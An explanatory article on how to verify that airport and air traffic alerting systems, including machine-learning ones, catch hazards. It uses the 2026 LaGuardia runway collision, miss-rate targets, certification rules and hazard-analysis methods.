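# Verifying AI in air traffic and airport safety: how to show that it catches the hazards it must

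## What these systems do, and how one missed a collision

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance from one another and from anything else on a runway. Controllers and pilots do most of this by looking, talking on the radio and following procedure. Automatic systems back them up by warning when two paths are about to meet. In the systems airports have used for decades, engineers wrote the rules for when to warn. Manufacturers and aviation authorities are now considering machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from examples, for this and related work. Anyone who has to approve such a system needs to know how often it will fail to warn when it should, but nobody can list all the circumstances in which that might happen.

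Warning systems that don't use machine learning can also miss hazards. On 22 March 2026, a conventional system at New York's LaGuardia Airport gave no alert before a landing jet hit a fire truck.

### The collision at LaGuardia

Air Canada Express flight 8646, a CRJ-900 regional jet from Montreal with 76 people aboard, was nearing runway 4 that evening when the tower controller cleared it to land at 23:35:07. A convoy of seven emergency vehicles needed to cross the same runway to reach a United Airlines jet whose crew had reported a strong odour. The fire truck at the front, Truck 1, asked for permission to cross, and the controller gave it at 23:37:04. The landing jet was then about 130 feet above the ground and a quarter of a mile away.

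The truck's crew read the clearance back and drove forward. At 23:37:12 the controller called for the truck to stop. The jet's wheels touched the runway about four seconds later. At 23:37:20 the controller called again, while the truck was still gaining speed, and the jet and the truck collided at about 23:37:24. The times of the controller's calls come from AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, which cites the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The times of touchdown and impact follow from the countdown on the cockpit recording, given in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026). The two accounts differ slightly. On the recording, the first stop call to Truck 1 comes nine seconds before the end, or at about 23:37:15. Three seconds before that call, the tower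 was telling a Frontier Airlines flight to hold position.

The collision killed the jet's two pilots, seriously injured six people and left 33 with minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). AP's *Firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia jet crash* (2026) reports that a firefighter in the truck heard "stop, stop, stop" but didn't know whom the controller meant, and that by the time he heard "Truck 1", the truck was on the runway. The truck had also driven past red runway entrance lights, which are a separate protection.

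One controller was handling both the runway and the ground traffic because his colleague was coordinating the response to the United jet. The NTSB described two controllers as normal for that shift. In August the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, determined that two other controllers had left an hour early, as ABC7 New York reported in *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026). The FAA moved to dismiss them, though Up in the Sky noted in *Na dodelijke crash* (2026) that nobody yet knows how much thin staffing contributed. The NTSB has not determined a cause, and at the end of August its final report was expected in about six months, according to *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, a CNN story published by KSL.

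### How ASDE-X turns signals into an alert

LaGuardia is one of 35 US airports with Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X). The NTSB recommended technology of this kind in 1991, and the FAA finished installing it at the 35 airports in 2011, according to International Airport Review (2011). ASDE-X is conventional software with rules specified by engineers, and the account that follows involves no trained model.

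The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)* lists five sources of data for the system. Surface radar sends out pulses and times the echoes, which gives the position of whatever reflected them, whether an aircraft, a truck or rain, but doesn't identify it. Multilateration uses transponders, which are radio units on aircraft and some vehicles that transmit an identity. Receivers around the airport record when each transmission arrives. If it reaches one receiver a microsecond before another, the transmitter is about 300 metres nearer to the first, and enough of these differences determine its position. ADS-B receivers pick up broadcasts in which an aircraft or vehicle gives its own satellite-derived position. The other two sources are the airport's approach radar and the flight-plan computer.

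Software then combines these reports into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, speed and direction. The software must assign each new report to an existing track or start a new one. This is easy for a transponder report, which identifies the object. A radar echo has no identity, so the software assigns it to the track with the nearest predicted position. When several trucks stand close together, their echoes merge and separate again, and the assignment becomes a guess.

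The last stage is the safety logic, which the FAA describes in *Section 7. Safety Logic Systems Operations Supervisor/CIC Procedures* as software that predicts the paths of landing and departing aircraft and of vehicles on runways, and sounds an alarm when it projects a collision. The real rules are more elaborate, but the core of any such prediction is a short calculation. Take two tracks with positions p₁ and p₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, and extend both in a straight line. A conflict exists if

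|(p₁ + v₁t) − (p₂ + v₂t)| < d for some t between 0 and T,

where d is the smallest acceptable distance and T is how far ahead the software looks. The calculation needs a good track for each party. It also yields nothing for a truck that stands still short of the runway, because a velocity of zero keeps the truck where it is for every value of t.

On 22 March ASDE-X had no good track of the truck. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system relied on radar alone, and just before the crash its display showed only two targets for the seven. The FAA's technical centre, quoted by AIN, found that vehicles "merging and unmerging" near the runway had made it impossible "to create a track of high confidence". In the replay, neither of the two radar returns crossed onto the runway. The system therefore could not correlate the truck's track with the airplane's and predicted no conflict,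 according to NTSB investigators quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. Flawed tracks had disrupted similar software before. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gertz (2007) addressed known anomalies in the ASDE-X data at Dallas/Fort Worth that were disrupting the logic of the airport's runway status lights, and reported that a package of corrections substantially reduced the anomalies' effect.

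ASDE-X has also prevented collisions. In Boston on 27 February 2023, a Learjet crew took off without clearance, across the path of a JetBlue flight landing on an intersecting runway. ASDE-X alerted the controller, who ordered the JetBlue crew to go around, and they broke off the landing about 30 feet above the ground, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. In San Diego that August, a controller had cleared a Cessna Citation to land on a runway where a Southwest Airlines 737 was waiting to depart. The system gave visual and aural alerts, FLYING reported. The Citation went around, and the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other, according to Funk (2025). At New York's Kennedy Airport in January 2023, an American Airlines 777 crossed in front of a Delta 737 that was on its takeoff run. The controller cancelled the takeoff five seconds after the alert, according to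 the NTSB.

Whether an alert would have saved flight 8646 is less clear. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said two days after the crash that investigators needed to do more work to find out, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In WTOP's *What to know about the safety system that failed*, Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA employee who helped design the ASDE systems, doubted that an alarm would have come much sooner than the controller's own call, because the computer cannot predict what a stopped vehicle will do. The timeline supports his view. If the LaGuardia controller had needed the same five seconds to react as the one at Kennedy, an alert would have had to sound before 23:37:07 to bring the first stop call forward, and the truck's crew was still reading back the clearance then. The five-second figure comes from one incident, and another controller might react faster. Still, a much earlier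 warning would have needed different information, such as the spoken clearances, which are not among the five sources on the FAA's list. Two parties had permission to use the same runway from 23:37:04, and software with access to both clearances could in principle have flagged the conflict before the truck moved.

Ten months earlier, on 12 May 2025, the FAA had recommended that airport operators fit their vehicles with transmitters that broadcast ADS-B. Its notice, *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025), or CertAlert 25-01, also pointed them to federal money for the transmitters. The notice was advisory, and the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, had not acted on it. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 April that LaGuardia's emergency vehicles now had trackers. On 13 May the FAA announced $16.5 million for transmitters on about 1,900 of its own vehicles,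 according to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* (2026), but Truck 1 belonged to the airport. A missing transmitter matters more at airports with a cheaper system that the FAA is now installing under its Surface Awareness Initiative. According to the FAA (2026), a vehicle without a transmitter does not appear on the controller's screen at all in that system, whereas an ASDE-X display shows it as an anonymous blue diamond.

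### Hazards, demands and misses

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as a vehicle on a runway where an aircraft is landing. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system ought to alert. A *miss* occurs when a hazard is present and the system gives no alert or gives it too late to act on. The LaGuardia collision was one demand and one miss. If ASDE-X had sounded at 23:37:22, its log would have recorded an alert, but the analyst should still have counted a miss because the alert would have come too late.

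A *safety net* is an automatic system, such as ASDE-X, that warns controllers or pilots when normal separation has failed or is about to fail. Its quality is hard to observe because it is rarely needed. In the cases above, ASDE-X gave an alert three of the four times it was needed. It also gave no alert in the Kennedy incident of April 2024, described below. These five cases cannot show how often ASDE-X misses a conflict, because investigators select serious events and near misses that nobody noticed are not counted.

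A *false alert* is one that the system gives when no hazard is present. Reducing false alerts tends to increase misses. Castaldo recalled that officials had feared controllers would learn to ignore a system with too many nuisance alarms, so they toned the alerts down until the alerts came "just in time to look up and see the accident". The FAA's operating rules for the safety logic also let staff suppress unwanted alerts in daily operation. A supervisor may put ASDE-X into a limited configuration to suppress persistent false alerts. Staff may mark off an area around construction work to keep it from triggering alarms. A manager may exclude a real target from the safety logic if it is likely to cause a nuisance alert. These measures are sensible, but each could let a later hazard pass without a warning.

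The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, traffic, equipment, and airport layout. According to the FAA, ASDE-X tracks vehicles with and without transponders, so a single truck without one was inside its domain. It is unclear from the agency's public description whether a tight group of seven such trucks was too. When the boundary is this vague, a system's owner cannot tell whether the system is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested.

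### Where else a miss matters

Surface conflict alerting is one of the jobs that engineers have automated or propose to give to machine learning. Guillaume Soudain, AI programme manager at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), listed several candidates in 2024. A missed hazard matters more when less time and fewer other protections remain after it.

When a surface alerting system misses a conflict, it can contribute directly to an accident, because the aircraft and the vehicle may be seconds apart and the people involved have already made their mistake. Some newer products warn the pilots instead of the tower. Honeywell's SURF-A gives a crew visual and audible alerts when their aircraft is on a collision course on the ground, and three Phoenix airports are to test it with ground vehicles, according to Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground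 Vehicles*.

Airborne conflict detection does the same job in the air. It runs either on the ground-based computers that controllers use or in a unit on each aircraft. At Burbank in February 2023, after a controller had let two jets come too close, the units on both aircraft gave their crews instructions for manoeuvring apart. A missed conflict can also contribute directly to a collision. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) listed the limitations of the traffic alerting systems on both aircraft among the problems it found.

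Soudain's *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* includes two other uses that rely on computer vision, the analysis of camera images. One is detecting debris on runways. A piece of metal can burst a tyre or enter an engine, so a missed detection contributes directly to harm if an aircraft reaches the object before an inspector does. The other is visual landing guidance, in which a model finds the runway in the image and estimates the aircraft's position relative to it. This model does more than raise alerts, because the pilot or autopilot may steer by its estimate. The main danger is therefore a wrong position that goes undetected.

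Traffic-flow planning software forecasts, hours ahead, how many flights will need the same airspace or runway, and proposes delays or new routes. The FAA's SMART tool is for this kind of work. Failing to foresee an overload affects safety indirectly, because controllers and safety nets can still prevent a collision. On the night of the LaGuardia crash, delays had pushed the number of flights after ten o'clock to more than double the number scheduled, which made the controllers busier.

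Mining safety data is slower still. Analysts search reports, radar recordings and flight data for signs of a hazard that has not yet caused an accident, and the FAA uses Palantir's Foundry software in this area. A miss does not cause an accident by itself, but it leaves the hazard in place for every later flight. The National Academies' study of the Washington collision found that the FAA had not consistently used the information it held to identify emerging hazards, as AVweb reported in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The number of misses per demand is almost impossible to count for such a tool, because the hazards it overlooks do not appear in its results.

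### Written rules and trained models

In a second incident at Kennedy, on 17 April 2024, one controller cleared a Swiss Airbus A330 for takeoff and another cleared four jets to cross the same runway. The Swiss crew saw the traffic and stopped. ASDE-X gave no alert. The NTSB explained in *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California* (2024) that the software treats an aircraft as departing only once it passes set thresholds for both acceleration and speed, and the A330 had not reached both. Because this rule is written down, an engineer can question and change the two thresholds, and can work out in advance which aircraft it will not treat as departing.

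A trained model has no such line. Its developers collect examples, say recordings of runway traffic, and label each one as a conflict (y = 1) or not (y = 0). They choose a formula f with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written θ, which turns a recording x into a score between 0 and 1. A training program then changes θ step by step so as to reduce the average error over all N examples,

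(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far a score lies from its label. In use, the system alerts when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alerts, so the old bargain that Castaldo described returns as a single number.

The developers choose the examples, the formula and the threshold, but not what the model does with a given recording. The model may have millions of parameters, and reading them does not explain its output. Good results on examples held back from training are evidence that the model will work well in service on recordings much like the examples. For a recording unlike any of them, no written rule determines the output. Soudain lists the regulator's version of this problem among EASA's concerns, as the "difficulty in keeping a comprehensive specification" when data replaces written requirements.

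Machine learning alone would not have supplied the information missing at LaGuardia, because a model using the same radar would have received the same two returns. It might have learned that a return that keeps splitting and merging often means a queue of vehicles, but only if its training data included enough such queues, and emergency convoys at a runway's edge are rare. A camera would have added new information, though fog and glare can obscure its view.

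### Three sources of a miss

A component can break, as when a radar stops turning or a receiver loses power. Engineers have long experience with such failures. They can measure how often parts of the same kind fail, and a spare can take over. If ASDE-X loses multilateration and ADS-B data together, it is designed to continue with radar alone. Every vehicle on the airport then appears as Truck 1 did, as a radar echo without an identity.

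Software can depart from its specification. For example, the specification might require an alert at or above a certain speed, but a programmer might write code that alerts only above it. Careful development and testing are meant to catch this kind of fault, because testers can check the software's output against the specification.

A system can also miss a hazard when everything works as specified, because the specification did not foresee the situation. The Kennedy incident of April 2024 is a clear example. On the NTSB's account, the sensors detected the A330 and the software applied its thresholds correctly as the aircraft began its takeoff towards four others. The system would have passed a test written from the specification. LaGuardia seems similar, though this is less certain while the investigation is open. The technical centre's explanation is that the vehicles were too close together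 for ASDE-X to form a confident track, which involves no broken part or programming error. However, the published findings do not show what the specification required of ASDE-X when vehicles without transponders are close together. If it required separate tracks, the software was at fault.

The line between those last two explanations is harder to draw for a trained model. Suppose the requirement is to "detect every vehicle on the runway" and the model misses a truck covered in snow. The model has departed from its specification, yet the training program worked correctly and the code contains no error. The model missed the truck because nobody thought to collect pictures of snow-covered trucks. Checking the code would not fix this, and a backup copy of the model would miss the same truck. Someone has to anticipate conditions like snow, or find another way to limit the harm from conditions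 that no one anticipated.

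## Setting the target: how many misses are tolerable

No amount of testing can confirm a manufacturer's claim that its runway alerter catches all hazards. Even after a thousand detections, a single miss would refute it. The claim also does not limit false alarms, so an alerter that sounded constantly would satisfy it.

Official guidance uses similar wording. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is an advisory circular on how aircraft manufacturers can show that their systems are safe enough. If a manufacturer relies on people responding to a warning, the FAA advises it to verify that the sensors and logic are "sufficient to always detect the situations" concerned. An engineer can come close to verifying this for an oil-pressure light, which compares one measurement with one limit, but a model that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all.

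### A claim that tests can check

A testable claim replaces "all" with a rate. For a runway alerter, the claim might be that, within its operational design domain, the system fails to alert at least 15 seconds before a collision on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, with 95% confidence. The numbers are illustrative for now, but omitting any part of the claim would leave a loophole.

The rate is per demand because a rate per hour makes a rarely needed system look better than it is. At an airport with 20 real conflicts a year, an alerter that was switched off would miss all 20. Its hourly rate might still seem tolerable, because it would average only one miss every 438 hours.

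The conditions matter because a miss rate is an average over them. Suppose a system never misses in clear weather but misses 1 demand in 20 in fog. If 1 demand in 100 occurs in fog, the overall miss rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the target. At an airport where 1 demand in 10 occurs in fog, the same system misses 1 in 200, which does not. A rate measured on one mixture of conditions can therefore be wrong for another, which is one reason EASA names the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges of machine learning.

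The 15 seconds give people time to act. The FAA advises that aircraft warnings should come while the crew can still prevent the catastrophe. On a runway, the controller has to notice the alert, decide what to do and speak. Then a pilot or driver has to react, and the vehicle has to stop or the aircraft has to climb away. If the controller takes five seconds, as at Kennedy in January 2023, ten remain for everything else. A jet landing at 140 knots covers about a kilometre in 15 seconds.

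The confidence level accounts for luck in testing. A system that misses 1 demand in 500 could easily get through 100 tests without a miss. Requiring 95% confidence means the test procedure would pass a system worse than the target no more than 5 times in 100. Stricter targets require more tests to reach the same confidence.

### Severity and frequency in aircraft

Aviation authorities base tolerable failure rates on the harm a failure could do. For large aircraft in the United States, 14 CFR 25.1309 regulates *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all cockpit displays. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. The table lists the frequencies from the FAA's circular beside runway events of the same severity from the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), which covers air traffic control. The frequencies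 apply only to the aircraft column.

| Severity | Effect of an aircraft failure | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Runway event of the same severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 or less | Conflict with ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 or less | Evasive action may be necessary, but an accident is never imminent |
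| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | Collision narrowly avoided, for example by less than 100 feet |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | Collision with at least one death |

The regulation's term for the last of these frequencies is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the condition to occur during the combined working life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so at one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09. European guidance on large aeroplanes sets the same upper limit, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

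The figure of one accident per billion hours is a share of the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute one accident per billion hours. The 100 is an assumption, and with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, the total would be one accident per million hours.

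The FAA treats the one-in-a-billion limit as a guideline, and meeting it provides only some of the evidence needed for approval. The agency accepts a calculated value up to about three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. The FAA is stricter about single failures. A manufacturer must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic.

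The circular's reasoning can also be used to set a target for an alerter. If a system failure would be catastrophic only when the crew received no warning, the combination of the failure and the missing warning must be extremely improbable. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. In a similar example, the FAA pairs a hidden failure that is present 1/1,000 of the time with a second failure that occurs once in a million hours, which gives one in a billion per hour. The tolerable miss rate therefore depends on how often the hazard arises without anyone else dealing with it.

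### Severity and frequency in air traffic control

The FAA's manual is for its Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control. Before a change to equipment or procedures, a panel identifies the hazards, judges how severe each credible effect would be, and then judges how likely it is. An effect is credible if it is reasonable to expect it within about 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. The panel then looks up the severity and likelihood in a matrix, which gives a high, medium or low risk. The FAA may not introduce a change while its risk is high.

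The likelihood bands have the same boundaries as those for aircraft, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a billion, but the unit may be an operation (such as a takeoff or landing), a flight hour or an hour of the system's running time. The FAA rates an extremely improbable catastrophic effect (less than 1 in a billion) as medium risk, or as high risk if a single failure or a common cause could cause it. A common cause is one condition that makes two supposedly independent protections fail together. The FAA's example is a pair of redundant computers running the same faulty software.

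A panel often has little history to go on. The FAA warns against assuming that something will not happen because it has not happened yet, and recommends modelling for rare effects. Where there are no data, the panel may use expert judgement. The likelihood in the matrix can therefore be anything from a count of events to an informed guess.

For equipment, the manual includes baseline ratings from earlier assessments. The loss of an alert function is rated "Major", on the reasoning that controllers would detect the conflict late but a pilot would still have time to avoid a collision. A false alarm is rated as having minimal or no safety impact. A panel may depart from these ratings if it gives detailed reasons. It should at least consider doing so for a runway alerter, because the "Major" rating assumes that someone else will prevent the collision, and an approver is most concerned with the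 conflicts in which nobody does.

European air traffic providers have no equivalent table. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), a provider that changes its systems must carry out a safety assessment and set safety criteria for the change. The regulation no longer mandates a common severity scheme, so each provider has to draw up its own for the risk analysis. Safety criteria are high-level goals, which the provider turns into detailed requirements. For a runway alerter, a criterion could be a limit on collisions per year, and one of the resulting requirements could be a limit on the miss rate. Providers have more freedom to fit the target to the airport, but they also have more to justify.

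### What an assurance level means

Design errors, unlike worn-out parts, do not occur at random, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. It therefore allows manufacturers to use *development assurance*, a planned set of activities meant to prevent or find errors in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous these activities must be.

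The grade of rigour is called the *assurance level*. Aircraft use the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A for catastrophic effects, through C for major ones, to E for none. Ground systems have comparable scales, called AL and SWAL, in which 1 is the most demanding. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard for machine learning, lists DO-178 as the software standard for aircraft, and DO-278 and ED-153 for air traffic systems. A more demanding level typically means more reviews, more thorough tests and more checks by people other than the developers.

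None of these activities measures how often the finished system fails. A DAL describes how the developers worked, so two programs developed to the same level can have very different failure rates. DAL A therefore does not mean "fails less than once in a billion hours", although both apply to failures with catastrophic effects. The departure rule behind the miss at Kennedy in April 2024 could pass through development at any level if everyone involved believed the requirement was right.

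SAE International and EUROCAE point out that the gap is wider for a trained model, because a reviewer cannot trace its low-level design directly to the requirements. They describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds. Their draft, which excludes the most demanding levels, still links rigour to severity, but it also requires developers to meet performance and data quality requirements. An approver therefore needs both the assurance level and a measured miss rate, because neither can be inferred from the other.

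### An invented airport and its target

The rest of the argument uses an invented system with invented figures. A machine-learning system watches the runways of an airport with 400,000 movements (takeoffs and landings) a year and alerts the tower to conflicts. Twenty real conflicts occur each year. Controllers, pilots and drivers resolve 19 of them unaided, and the remaining one ends in a collision unless the system alerts in time. The airport's goal is at most one collision in 1,000 years.

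All 20 conflicts are demands, including the 19 that people resolve. If m is the miss rate per demand, and every alert that comes in time averts a collision, then

collisions per year = 20 × (1/20) × m = m.

The goal of 0.001 collisions a year gives m ≤ 1/1,000, so the system may miss at most 1 demand in 1,000. At that rate it would miss one conflict in 50 years, and most such misses would be harmless because somebody else would resolve the conflict.

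Some of the assumptions behind this result are cautious. For example, an aircraft and a truck may pass clear of each other by luck even if nobody warns them. If that happened in half of the unresolved conflicts, the tolerable miss rate would double to 1 in 500.

The calculation also makes the dangerous assumption that the system is no more likely to miss the one conflict in 20 that people fail to resolve than any of the others. Fog could hide a truck from both a camera and the controller at once. In the worst case, every miss falls on a conflict that nobody else resolves, and the airport has a collision every 50 years instead of every 1,000, even though the system still misses only 1 demand in 1,000. The target should therefore apply to the conflicts that people are likely to overlook, which are the hardest to collect examples of. Fog that hides a hazard from both the system and the controller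 is also a common cause in the FAA's sense, so a panel would have to rate the risk as high whatever the calculated frequency.

The goal of one collision in 1,000 years is less strict than it sounds. At 400,000 movements a year, it equals 2.5 collisions per billion movements, which the FAA classes as "extremely remote". To qualify as "extremely improbable", collisions would have to occur less than once in 2,500 years, which requires a miss rate below 1 in 2,500. For new or modified systems, however, the FAA's unit is the operational hour. For a system that runs around the clock, the goal is then about 1.1 collisions per 10 million hours, which is only "remote". To be extremely improbable per hour, collisions would have to occur less than once in 114,000 years, which requires a miss rate below 1 in 114,000. The choice of unit changes the required miss rate by a factor of 46, the number of movements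 in an average hour, so readers of a safety document should check which unit "extremely improbable" refers to.

The number of airports also matters. If 35 airports, the number that have ASDE-X, each met the goal exactly, we could expect a collision at one of them about every 29 years.

### Late alerts and alerts without effect

The tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 covers every kind of miss. If s is the share of demands on which the system stays silent, and l is the share of its alerts that come too late to act on, the number of collisions per year is

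s + (1 − s) × l.

Suppose a supplier shows that its system fails to alert on exactly 1 demand in 1,000. Testers then find that 1 alert in 200 comes with less than 15 seconds to spare. Missed and late alerts together total about 6 in 1,000 demands, or one collision every 167 years. If late alerts used half of the allowance, at 1 in 2,000, the system could fail to alert on only 1 demand in 2,000. If 1 alert in 100 came late, the system could not meet the goal even if it always alerted, because late alerts alone would allow a collision every 100 years. A detection rate that leaves out timing can therefore be badly misleading.

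A timely alert can also fail to help if the controller is dealing with another emergency or somebody else is talking on the frequency. In the calculation, such an alert counts the same as a late one. If people fail to avert the collision after 1 timely alert in 100, the airport cannot meet its goal by improving the alerter. It needs another layer of protection or a faster way to warn the people who must act, such as an alert directly in the cockpit or the truck.

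Aircraft certification handles this problem by convention. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by crews or maintenance staff. If specialists agree that people will recognise a warning and that the response does not overload them, the safety analysis may treat the response as successful. The example makes a similar assumption, that every timely alert averts a collision. This simplifies the calculation but leaves out the chance that a timely alert fails to avert one. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 or more, it would use up the whole allowance.

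### The cost in false alerts

Suppose the system monitors 400,000 movements a year and gives one false alert per 10,000, or 40 a year. Real conflicts are rarer, at one per 20,000 movements, or 20 a year. They produce about 20 alerts, so two alerts in three are false. For nine alerts in ten to be real, the system could give only about two false alerts a year, or one per 180,000 movements.

Controllers may see an even worse record. People would have resolved 19 of the 20 real conflicts anyway, so alerts to those may seem unnecessary even though they are correct. Only about 1 alert in 60 concerns a conflict that nobody would otherwise have resolved. A controller could ignore the other 59 without a collision resulting, and so might learn to ignore that one too.

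The FAA gives a false alarm a low severity rating, but that rating considers the alarm in isolation, so it doesn't fully measure how much false alarms matter. If a false alarm causes a crew to reject a takeoff and this impairs the aircraft's performance, the event resembles one that the FAA rates as "Major". The larger concern is how false alarms affect the way people respond to later alerts, which Castaldo and his colleagues had in mind when they toned down the ASDE systems. For aircraft, the FAA asks manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts and to minimise false indications while detecting as many genuine failures as possible.

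Raising the alert threshold causes more misses but fewer false alerts, so a setting with more misses can be safer. Suppose that at the present setting the system misses 1 demand in 1,000 and gives 40 false alerts a year, and that controllers, tired of the false alerts, fail to act on 1 timely alert in 200. The airport then has a collision every 167 years. A higher threshold doubles the misses to 2 in 1,000 but cuts the false alerts to 10 a year, and controllers now fail to act on only 1 timely alert in 1,000. The interval between collisions rises to about 330 years, which still falls short of the goal.

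That result depends entirely on the invented response rates. To replace them with real ones, an airport would have to match its alert log with radio and track recordings to see how often, and how fast, controllers acted on real alerts. Ideally, this would be done at several towers with different rates of false alerts. Simply counting ignored alerts would be misleading, because a controller who has already told the truck to stop has no reason to react to the alarm. Until someone has measured this for the system in question, the approver should limit false alerts as well as misses, and should treat the controllers' response as an assumption that still needs evidence.

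## Listing the hazards and estimating what the list omits

The target of 1 miss in 1,000 demands covers every cause of a miss, including causes that nobody has thought of. Before anyone tests a system, analysts use several methods to list as many of these causes as they can. The LaGuardia convoy, whose seven vehicles appeared on the display as two targets, is a good test case for these methods. An analyst would have to list the merging of several vehicles into one target by the sensors to anticipate a similar miss by the invented runway alerter.

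### Functions and broken parts

*Functional hazard assessment* comes first because it needs only a description of what the system is for. Analysts list each function, ask what would happen if the system lost it or performed it wrongly or late, and rate how severe each outcome would be. The alerter's main function is to warn the tower of a conflict. For that function, the analysts would list a noticed loss (a blank screen), an unnoticed loss (a normal screen but no alert), a late alert, a false alert, and an alert for the wrong runway. The unnoticed loss is worse than the blank screen because controllers who know the system is off can watch the runway more closely.

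A merged convoy would cause an unnoticed loss, so the assessment covers its effect, but it doesn't identify the cause. The analysts could complete the whole table correctly without knowing how radar handles a group of trucks.

Analysts use *fault tree analysis* to find the causes of an unwanted event. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of the tree and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that can each cause it alone. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that lead to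 the top event.

For the example airport, the top event is a collision, which requires a conflict that people fail to resolve AND a miss by the alerter. Below the miss, an OR joins causes such as a dead sensor, a software crash and a broken loudspeaker. When causes are rare, their probabilities under an OR approximately add up. Five causes that each account for 1 miss in 10,000 demands give a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, which meets the target. But if 1 conflict in 100 involves a convoy (a tight group of vehicles) and the alerter misses 1 in 10 of those, this adds another 1 in 1,000. The true miss rate is then 1.5 in 1,000, which does not meet the target. An analyst who left out convoys would still calculate 1 in 2,000 and could not find the omission by checking the arithmetic.

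*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. The analyst takes each component, asks how it could fail, and follows the effects upward. A radar, for example, can stop turning or report a wrong position. But a radar that is working normally can also merge the echoes of two vehicles that are close together, and this gets onto the list only if the analyst counts a known limitation as a failure.

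### Unsafe commands with nothing broken

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is meant to close this gap. Its developer, Nancy Leveson, writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and diagram which people or systems command which others, and what information comes back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could cause each unsafe command.

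Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the alerter, they are:

- The system gives no alert when a vehicle enters the runway ahead of a landing aircraft.
- It gives a wrong alert, such as one for another runway.
- It gives the alert too late.
- It stops the alert while the vehicle is still on the runway.

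To explain the missing alert, the analysts ask how the system's picture of the runway could differ from the real runway. The system may have merged nearby vehicles into one track, which could also explain an alert that stops too soon, if the vehicle's track disappears into its neighbour's. The diagram also includes people, such as the tower controller, whose clearance to the truck is a command that is unsafe if an aircraft already has permission to land. An analyst who considers this command may ask why the alerter receives no information about clearances.

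STPA is therefore the most likely of these methods to identify the convoy hazard, but it could still miss it. An analyst with no experience of surface radar could answer the question about differing pictures with only "sensor failure" and "delayed data". Having a radar technician or an airport firefighter on the team might matter more than the choice of method.

### What comparisons of the methods found

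Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an airborne collision avoidance system. Each group used each analysis method once, on a different system each time, and wrote safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
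|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements. The groups had only two hours per task, so those using STPA may have run out of time. The comparison uses three group reports per method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement or the total counts shared requirements more than once. The figures therefore don't show how much the lists overlapped, or how many requirements all three methods missed.

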